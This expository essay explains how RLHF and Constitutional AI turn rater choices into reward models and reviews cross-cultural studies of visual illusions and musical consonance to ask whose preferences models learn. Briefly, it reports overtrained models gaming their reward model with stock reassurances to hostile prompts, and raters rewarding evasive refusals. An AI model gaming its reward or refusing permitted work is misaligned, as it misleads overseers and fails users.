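# Cultural variation in human judgments and what it means for training AI on human preferences

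## How human judgments enter model training, and how cultures are compared

Preference-based alignment trains an AI model towards outputs that people, or models standing in for them, judge to be better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention after ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can choose between two attempts. They often describe the resulting model as aligned with human values. Psychologists, anthropologists and survey researchers have spent decades recording how perception, taste and moral judgment differ between societies and generations. If those differences are large, a model that learns from people's choices learns the choices of some people and not others. How much this matters depends on how large the differences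 are and what causes them.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, and after this training it only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of such a model completing a line about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with fragments of web pages about legislation and the calendar. Developers therefore train the model on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to reply, before they train it on human preferences.

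Suppose a user tells a model that her mother is ill and wants her to come home, but that she has just been offered a job abroad, and asks what she should do. Her message is the prompt. The model generates two candidate responses. Response X encourages her to take the job and helps her plan paid care, while response Y encourages her to go home and ask the employer to wait. A rater, a person who compares or scores outputs for a dataset, reads both and picks one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced even these ratings to a win for one response before training on them. A response can win without being good if the rater thinks it is better than the alternative. A preference dataset consists of thousands of such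 records, each containing a prompt, the candidate responses and the rater's choice.

The developer then fits a reward model, a model that predicts, as one number, how much raters would like an output. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of the prompt and response into a score. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. Write r(x) for the reward of response x and r(y) for the reward of response y. The probability that a rater chooses x over y is then

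$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

If X has a reward of 2 and Y has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose X about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. The prediction is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when X's reward is higher by 3.

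Fitting works in the opposite direction, estimating rewards from choices. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. If the model's reward for X is 1 higher than its reward for Y, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for X and 1.31 for a vote for Y. The procedure adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. If 73 of 100 raters choose X, the best-fitting difference is about 1, but that number doesn't show who the other 27 were or whether they had anything in common. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and recommends the Bradley–Terry model because its loss is simple, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences.

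In the last step, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually limit how far the language model can move from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgments and too much training against it exploits its errors. In one experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, overtrained models told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their replies to hostile prompts.

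The method took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 raters and fitted the reward model on comparisons for some 33,000 prompts. Raters then preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a small group's judgments can evidently change a model's behaviour substantially. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. They added that no one can train a system that fits everyone's preferences at once.

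### When a model does the rating

Models, rather than people, now routinely do much of the rating used in training. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Large developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows the exact mix of human and model labels they use.

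The method goes back to *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two responses. For each comparison, they drew one principle at random and gave it to a language model with the conversation and the two responses, marked A and B. The probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B" became the label. They mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then continued training as in RLHF. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude and explained that Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Other developers have a model write a checklist of criteria for each prompt and then grade responses against it.

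Written principles make training more open. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) contrasts values stated explicitly in a document with values implicit in a large body of human feedback. Anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one of them, which nobody can do with tens of thousands of comparisons.

This still leaves the question of whose judgment counts. Under one of the 16 principles, the model doing the rating chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principle doesn't specify whether that person would tell the daughter to go home, so the model decides based on what it has learned about "wise" and "polite" from its training text and earlier human feedback. The judgment therefore comes partly from the people who wrote the principles and partly from the people whose writing and ratings shaped the model. Bai and colleagues conceded that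 they had picked their principles in "a fairly ad hoc" way. They thought that a wider group should revise the principles, and that the principles should vary with where developers deploy the model. They also held that a developer cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if it stays hidden.

Labels from models may also hide disagreement that human labels would have shown. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than synthetic data. Some of what developers treat as unwanted noise in human data is people from different backgrounds choosing differently. A single model that reads the daughter's dilemma the same way every time would produce labels that show little of this disagreement.

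Cultural differences in judgment cause more difficulty for some kinds of training than for others. A developer can label answers to a mathematics problem by checking them against the correct result, which is the same in Lagos and in Oslo. The difficulty arises with prompts on which reasonable people prefer different answers.

### How researchers compare cultures

Psychology faced a version of the rater problem earlier. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) pointed out that researchers routinely made claims about "people" based on experiments with a narrow group, whom they called WEIRD (from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies). They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries,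 which held 12% of the world's population. In the leading social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

A narrow sample is a problem only if people differ, so Henrich and colleagues gathered the comparative studies they could find, on subjects from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning. They arranged these as a series of contrasts between industrialised and small-scale societies, Western and non-Western industrialised societies, Americans and other Westerners, and university-educated Americans and other Americans. They found substantial variation in many of these areas, with WEIRD participants frequently at the extreme. They took no position on the causes, which might include social learning, a response to the physical environment or, in some cases, genes. They also expected a full count to turn up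 many similarities between peoples, but argued that psychologists could not yet tell which findings were universal because they had mostly studied WEIRD populations.

They also said that a narrow sample is good enough when there is evidence that the trait varies little, or when the sample sits near the middle of the human range. Both conditions also apply to a pool of raters. A developer with 40 raters from two countries needs one of these conditions to hold for the particular judgment those raters make before calling the result human preference in general.

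Henrich and colleagues left out personal values because researchers already expected those to differ. The main source on values is the World Values Survey, which has repeatedly measured social, moral and political attitudes in many countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed its answers into two axes. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, parental authority and national pride, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to individual autonomy and tolerance of people who live differently. The Inglehart–Welzel map plots each country's position on both axes.

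The World Values Survey's *Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* groups countries with similar values into cultural zones, and its two axes divide the map into four quadrants. The zones include a Confucian one with Japan, China and South Korea, and an African-Islamic one with Egypt, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zones don't always match geographic regions; the Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

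*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports that the map's two axes account for over 70% of the variance between countries in answers to the survey. This figure does not measure how much people within a country differ. Saakyan and colleagues preferred the map to its main rival, the cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, because Hofstede's figures began as a survey of IBM employees and no one has updated them through comparable later rounds.

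Countries' positions on the map also change over time. The World Values Survey reports that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to each other since the early 1980s, while populations as a whole have drifted towards secular and self-expression values as they became richer and better educated. It calls this drift "emancipatory moral progression", but describing the measured change as progress is a value judgment, and a fairly WEIRD one.

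### What a difference in ratings may mean

Raters in two countries might score response X, the one that favours the job abroad, from 0 to 4 for how caring it is. If the average is 3 in one country and 1 in the other, at least three things could produce that gap.

- **They perceive differently.** Raters in the second country notice a coldness in the wording that raters in the first do not. With pictures and sounds, such a difference may start with what people see and hear.
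- **They value differently.** Both groups read the tone in the same way and see that X puts a career ahead of a parent, and only the second group thinks this wrong.
- **They use the scale or read the question differently.** Both groups think equally well of X, but the second seldom gives anyone a high mark. Or its members took "caring" to mean caring towards the mother, and the first group took it to mean caring towards the user.

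Differences in how raters use a scale are the easiest to deal with. Bai and colleagues warned that their 0-to-4 harm scores might be poorly calibrated, since each worker may grade differently. Asking for comparisons removes much of the problem because a rater who marks everything low can still say whether X is better than Y. This is a good reason for RLHF to use pairwise comparisons.

Raters who compare two responses can still interpret the question differently. In Anthropic's earlier work, raters were asked to choose the more harmless response, and many apparently rewarded evasive ones because refusing to answer harms nobody. For the 2022 tests, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The measured gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one also trained to be harmless was much smaller than before. They attributed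 this to the new instruction, though they had also switched to a different supplier of raters. If one added instruction can have that effect, raters who make different unstated assumptions can produce a gap between countries even when their values are the same.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, raised the same worry about cross-cultural psychology. They accepted the criticism of narrow samples, but suggested that the varied results of economic games, in which participants divide or contribute money, might reflect different interpretations of the situation more than deep psychological differences. A player who sees the experimenter's money as a gift to be reciprocated may divide it differently from one who sees it as winnings, even if they agree about fairness. Culture may shape these interpretations, but the difference is still shallower, and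 a clearer explanation of the game might remove it.

These causes call for different responses in training. Developers can use arithmetic to correct for differences in how raters use a scale, and better instructions to correct for misread questions. A difference in perception may mean that the same output strikes two audiences differently, so each needs its own version. If raters value different things, better measurement only makes the disagreement clearer, and someone has to decide how the model should handle it.

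### Countries, people and cultures

A report that countries differ tells readers little unless it gives the size of the difference alongside the spread of answers within each country. Without both, readers can easily mistake a gap between two national averages for a gap between two kinds of person. Suppose that 60% of people in one country prefer X and 40% in another do. The majorities are opposed, but two people drawn at random from the same country will disagree 48% of the time, and two people drawn from different countries will disagree 52% of the time, only four percentage points more. If the shares were 95% and 5%, people would disagree about 10% of the time within each country and about 90% of the time between them.

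Researchers use a rater's country as a proxy for the culture that formed them. Saakyan and colleagues found that current safety datasets do not record the culture raters identify with, and give at most a country of birth, residence or nationality. These can differ for the same person. Someone who moved last year may still be unfamiliar with the habits of the country they live in, and someone with two passports may report the one that earns higher pay on a crowd-working platform. For these reasons, Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence, and country of birth to nationality.

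Even a correct country of birth is only a rough guide to a rater's culture. Large countries contain many languages, religions and ways of life, some of which extend across borders, and the people who sign up for online rating work are seldom representative of the local population. Placing a rater on the Inglehart–Welzel map by country assigns that person the country's average values. The map also has no separate points for small-scale societies, which supply some of the sharpest contrasts in the review by Henrich and colleagues.

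## Visual illusions in different societies

If people in two societies see the same picture differently, their ratings of it can differ even when they share the same values. Psychologists have looked for such differences in perception for more than a century, mostly using visual illusions. The one they have used most is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length with short fins at each end. On one line the fins spread outwards, away from the line, and on the other they fold back over it like arrowheads. Most people see the line with the outward fins as longer.

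To measure the illusion, an experimenter varies the lengths of the two lines until the viewer judges them equal. If the arrowhead line has to be 20% longer before they look the same, the viewer has a 20% illusion, and a viewer unaffected by the fins scores zero. The philosopher Jerry Fodor emphasized that people who have measured the lines still see one as longer. Clearer instructions would therefore not remove a real difference between societies.

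### From the Torres Strait to Evanston

The anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers took the figure to the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, and published his results in 1901. Each participant slid part of a device resembling a box lid until the lines looked equal, and repeated this ten times. Every Murray Islander he tested showed the illusion, though Rivers called it "distinctly less marked" than in English adults. He thought the islanders focused differently on the task. In 1905, using a better instrument in India, he found that the herding Todas had a weaker illusion than the English, while the forest-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas had the strongest of any group. Amir and Firestone (2025) ran modern statistics on his summary tables in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* Only five of the fifteen possible comparisons between groups were significant, and most of those five compared people who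 had used different versions of the device.

The study that made the illusion famous among anthropologists was far larger. Marshall Segall and two colleagues published its first results in 1963 and a book in 1966. *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968) reprints the book's conclusions. Over six years, fieldworkers showed drawings of five illusions to 1,878 people in the United States and 14 non-European locations. For each drawing, participants indicated the longer of two segments. The fieldworkers drew the segments separate from the fins so that participants could easily tell segment from fin, and gave everyone a short comprehension test first.

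American and European participants were significantly more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than the non-Western samples. Henrich and colleagues later made this their leading example of how unusual WEIRD people are. They reported that one line had to be about a fifth longer than the other before American undergraduates judged the two equal, while the effect among the San, foragers of the Kalahari, was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are the two ends of the range, and both come from small samples. The site list compiled by Amir and Firestone gives 30 undergraduates and 46 San.

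### The carpentered world

Segall and colleagues thought people learn to see the illusion from their surroundings. Someone who grows up among rectangular buildings constantly sees right-angled corners as slanting lines, and learns to read slanting lines as depth. The psychologist Richard Gregory explained that the far corner of a room, where two walls meet the ceiling and the floor, looks like the line with spreading fins, and the near edge of a building looks like the line with arrowheads. If two lines cast images of equal length on the eye, the farther one must be longer, so the visual system enlarges it. This adjustment is correct in a room, but on paper it makes the line with spreading fins look longer even when the two lines are equal. People who have spent less time around carpentered corners should make the adjustment less.

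The same kind of reasoning gave a different prediction for the horizontal–vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a level one of the same length. In open country, a long stretch of ground takes up little height in the visual field, so plains dwellers should be the most susceptible and forest dwellers the least. The results fit this prediction with some exceptions, and many of the non-Western samples had a stronger illusion than the Western ones. Segall and colleagues rightly put most weight on this reversal, because general confusion about the test could explain weak effects on every figure but doesn't easily explain why a group would be less susceptible to one illusion and more susceptible to another.

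They also acknowledged that their data on age did not show the illusion growing stronger during childhood, which it should do if people learn it. They could not explain the exact position of each society either.

### The illusion without corners

Amir and Firestone argue that the illusion is "almost certainly" not a product of culture. Their evidence comes mostly from outside cross-cultural psychology:

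- **Animals.** Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish chose the line with spreading fins. They had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons have also shown the illusion, though dogs in one experiment did not.
- **Natural scenes.** Howe and Purves (2005) scanned outdoor scenes with a laser, so that they knew the distance to every point in each image. They then looked for places that matched the parts of the figure. Lines with spreading fins tended to come from physically longer things, even among grass and trees. Adding scenes with buildings made the tendency no stronger.
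- **Curves and dots.** The illusion survives when semicircles replace the fins, and even when the figure consists of nine dots in three groups.
- **Touch.** Suzuki and Arashida (1992) had blindfolded people trace raised versions of the figure with a finger. The arrowhead line had to be 30% longer to feel equal, against 28% by sight.
- **Restored sight.** Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, shortly after surgery for dense cataracts that they had apparently had from birth. All nine showed the illusion on every version of the figure.

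The experiment with the nine children bears most directly on the question. Henrich and other colleagues criticised it in 2022 for its tiny sample, its crude measure and the possibility that the children had seen more in early life than the researchers knew. Amir and Firestone answer that nine out of nine is very unlikely by chance, and that a crude measure can still settle whether an illusion exists. Some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark before surgery, but nobody thinks that being able to do so teaches a person what the corners of rooms look like. People blind from birth also show the illusion by touch, about as strongly as sighted people do.

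The old field data also have problems. Segall's fieldworkers recorded rectangular houses at nearly every site. The Bété of Ivory Coast, who had rectangular houses, doors and windows, were among the least susceptible groups, as were labourers at a South African gold mine. The Zulu, most of whom lived in round huts, were slightly above average. Many fieldworkers relied on interpreters and were unsure what participants had been told. One admitted feeling an urge, after testing 10 or 20 people, to ask anyone who gave an unexpected answer to think again. A 1970 study by other researchers in South Africa found the opposite pattern, with rural Xhosa participants more susceptible than urban ones.

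Amir and Firestone also object that Segall and colleagues excluded more than half the participants in some samples because their answers looked inconsistent. Including everyone brings the Zulu results closer to those of the Western samples. The exclusions probably matter less for the general result, because Segall and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 1,878 people and reported substantially the same findings.

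This evidence is very hard to reconcile with the claim that people need carpentry, or anything else peculiar to the West, to see the illusion at all. It counts less against the claim that surroundings make the illusion somewhat stronger or weaker, because the fact that guppies see the illusion doesn't show whether two human groups see it equally strongly. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* (2018) gives a better idea of how large such differences are likely to be. Five-year-olds in Germany, Japan and rural Cameroon adjusted the length or size of a red shape in four illusions, including the Müller-Lyer. The average illusion was 20.1% in Germany, 17.7% in Japan and 13.9% in Cameroon. Culture accounted for about 15% of the variation between children, so most of the variation was within groups.

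Vision scientists still don't agree on what explains the illusion. In November 2026, Foley's *This optical illusion has stumped scientists for decades* reported new doubts about the usual explanation.

### Rectangles and circles

A newer dispute concerns the Coffer illusion, a pattern of short black, white and grey lines. Many viewers see rows of sunken rectangular panels, like those on a door, but the same lines also form circles. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared people in the United Kingdom and United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. The villagers were Himba, a people who traditionally herd cattle and live in round huts. In the team's preprint on the Coffer illusion, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of the British and American participants saw rectangles first or exclusively,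 while 96% of the Himba villagers saw circles first or exclusively.

The researchers asked people what they saw, then whether they could see any other shapes. *What you see reveals where you come from* (blue News, 2025) breaks down their answers.

| Group | Only rectangles | Rectangles, then circles | Circles, then rectangles | Only circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and UK | 81% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
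| Namibian town | about 1% or less | 13% | 67% | 19% |
| Himba villages | under 2% | under 3% | 48% | 48% |

This is a far bigger difference than any in the Müller-Lyer data. Two people from the same group would nearly always agree on which shape they saw first, while a Londoner and a villager would nearly always disagree. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that exposure to right angles may be the cause, but the town results support this only slightly. About 86% of the townspeople saw circles first, which is much closer to the villagers' result than to the Londoners', even though the townspeople live among more rectangular buildings than the villagers. Townspeople and villagers also differ from Londoners in schooling, exposure to screens and familiarity with printed patterns. The *Scientific American* article "Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart" likewise cautions that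 nobody has yet shown that the shapes of buildings cause the difference.

*Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, a companion preprint, extends the comparison to other figures. In the Café wall illusion, straight parallel lines between staggered black and white tiles appear to tilt. In curvature blindness, some smooth wavy lines appear to zigzag. The researchers also used figures in which viewers normally fill in the missing or hidden part of a shape. Rural Namibians often failed to see effects that were obvious to British and American participants, and the reverse also happened. Kroupin and colleagues present these results as a direct challenge to Amir and Firestone. Kawakatsu's (川勝, 2026) October article on the work, *育った環境で「見える世界」が違う*, still relied on the third version of the preprint.

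### Seeing and noticing

Amir and Firestone classify the Coffer result as a difference in attention. The picture contains both rectangles and circles, and people may notice different shapes even if their visual systems process lines in the same way. About half the villagers found the rectangles once the researcher asked for other shapes, which fits this explanation. However, 81% of British and American participants never found the circles, which fits less well unless a habit of attention can persist after a direct question. The Café wall and curvature figures are harder to explain this way because a viewer who attends to the lines should see the tilt or the zigzag.

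Differences in method complicate any comparison with the older work. Segall's participants chose the longer of two segments, and Rivers's moved a slider. The Coffer participants had to describe what they saw, sometimes through translation. One Himba woman who saw the circles said she saw "houses". Earlier researchers had written that the Himba language has no words for geometric shapes, but Amir and Firestone found such words in a dictionary, and most of the Himba in Kroupin's research used them. So a missing vocabulary probably isn't the explanation, though some differences in answers to an open question will always come from what people think is worth mentioning.

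Other experiments with the Himba also suggest that attention plays a large part. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion* (De Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues, 2007) tested eight Himba and eight English adults. For the two circles to look equal, the one among large circles had to be about 5.6% wider for the English participants, but only 1.6% wider for the Himba. The Himba correctly picked the larger circle 96% of the time, compared with 83% for the English. De Fockert and colleagues suggested that the Himba concentrate on local detail, perhaps because herders must recognise individual cattle by their markings. *Reduced Distractibility in a Remote Culture* supports this, finding that surrounding items interfered less with identifying a target for Himba participants than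 for Westerners.

Some illusions are weaker among people in remote places, but others are stronger. Linnell and colleagues (2018) tested two illusions in which the surroundings change how light a grey patch looks, and found that one was stronger and the other weaker in traditional Himba than in urban groups. People also don't seem to have one general style of looking. In *The Development of Context-Sensitive Attention in Urban and Rural Brazil* (2020), context misled people from São Paulo more than villagers from the Amazon, and the city dwellers also remembered more of the background in pictures. But the two groups described pictures in much the same way, and people's results on one task did not consistently predict their results on another.

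### Captions, backgrounds and other rating tasks

For raters, the clearest consequence is in how people describe images. A team led by the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank compared people in the United States and China on several tasks and, as Scientific American reports, found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion but did find one in descriptions. Shown a red bicycle on a bright lawn, Chinese participants tended to say more about the grass and American participants more about the bicycle. If raters had to choose between a caption detailed about the bicycle and one detailed about the lawn, a reward model fitted to American choices would plausibly learn to favour the bicycle caption, even though nobody had specified that preference. Something similar may already happen through training text. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models which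 describe images show a similar difference between Japanese and English. The Brazilian results suggest that this difference may not appear between every pair of cultures.

Culture could also affect how well raters spot faults in pictures. In an experiment by Masuda and Nisbett (2006), Japanese participants noticed changes to the background of a scene faster than Americans did. If that carries over to generated images, American raters might miss a warped building behind the main figure more often than Japanese raters would. This is a guess, because the experiment used a different kind of task, and Amir and Firestone note that some findings in this line of research have not replicated well. A developer could avoid much of the problem by telling raters to inspect the background.

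Recognising some images also takes practice. In *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) used photographs reduced to pure black and white, which are hard to make out without a cue. Given a cue, American adults recognised the pictures, but the Pirahã, Amazonian hunter-gatherers with little exposure to modern visual media, mostly did not. Ratings of sketches, logos or heavily stylised images might therefore depend on experience with pictures. However, people who rate outputs online have spent years looking at screens, so an ordinary preference dataset is unlikely to contain differences as sharp as those found with the Pirahã or the Himba villagers. Such differences matter more for claims that a model sees the way humans in general do.

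Most rating work does not involve visual illusions, and illusions of length give no reason to expect disagreement about whether an essay is clear, a proof is correct or a daughter should go home to her ill mother. Even with pictures, a difference of a few per cent in the apparent size of a circle would rarely change which of two images someone prefers. These experiments also did not measure what people liked, which is what learned scores of beauty are meant to predict. People who see the same thing can still answer differently. In *When stripes in clothes deceive* (2026), participants from both an Eastern and a Western culture saw a dress with horizontal stripes as thinner than a plain one, although some of them believed that such stripes make the wearer look wider. A rater who answers from that belief, without looking closely, would disagree with raters who judge by looking, even if they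 all see the dress the same way.

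## Musical consonance among the Tsimane' of Bolivia

Preference-based alignment depends on what people like, which illusions don't test. Some of the best evidence on whether people learn their likes comes from music. Most Western listeners find the notes C and G pleasant together, or consonant, and C and F sharp harsh, or dissonant. Scientists have commonly assumed that the preference for consonance is biological, but some composers and ethnomusicologists have considered it a product of Western music. The question is hard to settle because nearly everyone has heard a lot of Western music.

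### Simple ratios and rough sounds

A single musical note contains many tones. Someone who sings a note at 200 hertz (vibrations per second) also produces fainter tones, called harmonics, at 400, 600, 800 hertz and so on. G has one and a half times the frequency of the C below it, so if the C is at 200 hertz, the G is at 300 and has harmonics at 600 and 900. Every tone in the pair is then a multiple of 100, so together they resemble the harmonics of one note at 100 hertz. F sharp has about 1.41 times the frequency of C, so its tones fall at about 283, 566 and 849 hertz, which don't fit into a series with those of the C. Psychologists use the word harmonicity for how closely a sound matches a single harmonic series.

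Roughness is a different property. Two tones at 440 and 470 hertz drift in and out of step 30 times a second, so the combined sound gets louder and softer at that rate. This is called beating, and at about 15 to 100 beats a second listeners hear a harsh buzz, or roughness. In the 19th century the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that consonance is the absence of roughness. *Musical consonance* (McBride, 2025) describes this as still one of three leading theories. The other two are that people like harmonicity and that they like whatever they have heard often. The three theories are hard to separate by testing Western listeners, because to them C and G played together are smooth, harmonic and familiar.

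Researchers can separate roughness from the other factors by using headphones to play one tone to each ear. The notes stay the same, but the sound waves never mix, so the beating almost disappears. To separate the effect of familiarity, researchers need listeners who grew up without harmony.

### The 2016 experiments

The Tsimane', a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon, sing and play instruments, but almost always one person at a time. *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) reports that the researchers were sceptical of this at first and asked pairs of Tsimane' musicians to perform together. Most were reluctant, and the few who tried could not coordinate.

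The researchers tested 64 Tsimane' in Santa Maria, a village that had no electricity and was accessible only by canoe. They compared this group with 26 people in the small town of San Borja, 24 in the Bolivian capital, La Paz, 25 Americans with almost no musical experience and 23 Americans who had played an instrument for at least two years. Participants heard one sound at a time and said whether they liked or disliked it, and whether a little or a lot. The sounds included consonant and dissonant chords, some made from synthetic notes and some from recorded notes of a trained singer.

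The American musicians strongly preferred the consonant chords, and the American non-musicians preferred them somewhat less strongly. The preference was even weaker in La Paz and San Borja, but still statistically significant. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant.

Such a result could also come from people who did not understand the question or did not care about any of the sounds. McDermott and colleagues therefore included recordings of laughs and gasps, and all five groups preferred the laughs. They also played pairs of tones close in pitch, which sounded rough when both ears heard both tones and smooth when each ear heard only one. These sounds were as unfamiliar to the Tsimane' as the chords were, but all five groups preferred the smooth ones.

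In 2015 the team tested 50 other Tsimane', none of whom owned a radio, and 47 American musicians. This time they also used Tsimane' songs. They recorded singers repeating a phrase, shifted the pitch of one repetition and played it together with another to create harmony. The Americans preferred the consonant versions even though they did not know the music. The Tsimane' had no such preference, but they consistently liked some songs more than others.

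### Hearing a difference and not minding it

The Tsimane' can hear the acoustic difference that Western listeners care about. In the 2015 tests, they judged whether a sound contained one note or two. Sometimes the only clue was that half of the harmonics were out of tune. They did worse than the Americans but much better than chance. Those who did best were just as indifferent to dissonance as the rest.

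In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians*, McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020) played pairs of notes to Boston residents and Tsimane' participants. Both groups more often mistook two notes for one when the notes were consonant. The same participants also rated the pairs. The preference for consonance was 1.21 standard deviations in Boston and 0.10 among the Tsimane', which was too small to distinguish from zero. The preference for smooth over rough tones was 0.75 standard deviations in Boston and 1.47 among the Tsimane'. These results make it unlikely that the gap in consonance ratings comes from a difference in perception or a misunderstood question.

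Barbieri, Sarasso and colleagues (2026), in *This sounds important*, recorded the brain activity of 22 newborns, who were about 40 hours old on average. Their brains responded differently to a change of pitch when the sounds were consonant than when they were dissonant, which suggests that people can tell the two apart from birth. The study doesn't show that newborns like one more than the other, and the Tsimane' results are a good reason not to infer a preference from the ability to tell them apart.

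Some music psychologists think the 2016 conclusion went too far. Armitage, Lahdelma and colleagues point out in *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* (2023) that the experiments left out the most dissonant chords. They also note that when both ears heard both tones, the Tsimane' did dislike the two narrowest intervals, the minor and major second, which Western theory counts as dissonant. McDermott and colleagues had reported this dislike themselves, but they attributed it to roughness and argued that musical sounds are seldom rough enough for it to matter. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the definition of dissonance should include roughness. Both sides agree that the Tsimane' dislike roughness and that nobody has found them to dislike a wide dissonant interval such as C with F sharp.

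Armitage and colleagues describe a similar split in fieldwork with the Kalash and Kho peoples of northwest Pakistan, who disliked a very rough cluster of notes, as British listeners did, but did not share the British preference for the major chord. McBride concludes that dislike of roughness is the most consistent finding across cultures, with a few exceptions, such as mixed results from two very small samples in Nepal.

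People who share a dislike of a sound can still rate it differently. In sutartinės, a traditional style of Lithuanian women's singing, the voices stay so close in pitch that they beat against each other, and singers value the bell-like effect. Armitage and colleagues played a rough interval of this kind before showing a word, and asked people to classify the word as positive or negative. Sutartinės singers, other Lithuanians and two groups of English speakers were all slightly slower when the word's meaning clashed with the sound, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the singers rated the interval 3.5 on average and the other Lithuanians rated it 2.1. But English-speaking non-musicians rated it 3.4, so familiarity with the style can't be the only influence on the ratings.

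### Villagers with more and less outside contact

If people learn to like consonance, the preference should appear among Tsimane' who have more contact with the outside world. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues tested this in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, published online in October 2025 and in the journal *Cognition* in 2026. Some Tsimane' villages had recently gained electricity and mobile phone coverage, while others remained hard to reach.

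The researchers built an index of "global integration" from 16 questions. Four were about access to towns, such as how far away the nearest one was and how often the person visited. Four were about work, trade, schooling and knowledge of Spanish, four about electricity, television, phones and radios, and four about churchgoing, hymns, singing and playing an instrument. Each answer scored between 0 and 1, for a maximum total of 16. They did not ask directly about Western music because they doubted a survey could measure exposure to it accurately.

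In 2023 and 2024 they tested 107 villagers and split them into less and more integrated groups at the median score of 6.08. The 52 less integrated villagers averaged 4.2, and the 55 more integrated villagers averaged 8.1. Everyone chose from the same four answers as in 2016. The table gives p-values, the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

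| Preference | Less integrated villagers | More integrated villagers | Difference between the groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consonant over dissonant intervals (two notes) | Not significant (p = .32) | Significant (p = .03) | Not significant (p = .31) |
| Consonant over dissonant chords (three or four notes) | Not significant (p = .09) | Significant (p = .04) | Not significant (p = .60) |
| Harmonic over inharmonic tones | Not significant (p = .19) | Significant (p < .001) | Significant (p = .0003) |
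| Smooth over rough tones | Significant (p < .0001) | Significant (p < .0001) | Not significant (p = .99) |

The claim that integration matters depends on the last column, which reports a test of whether the preference differs between the two groups (an interaction, in statistical terms). Finding a significant preference in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose the average preference is 0.11 points in one group and 0.05 in the other, each with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.05. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.07, so chance could easily produce it. Similarly, the actual results for intervals and chords show a small preference among the more integrated villagers, but they don't show that the two groups differ.

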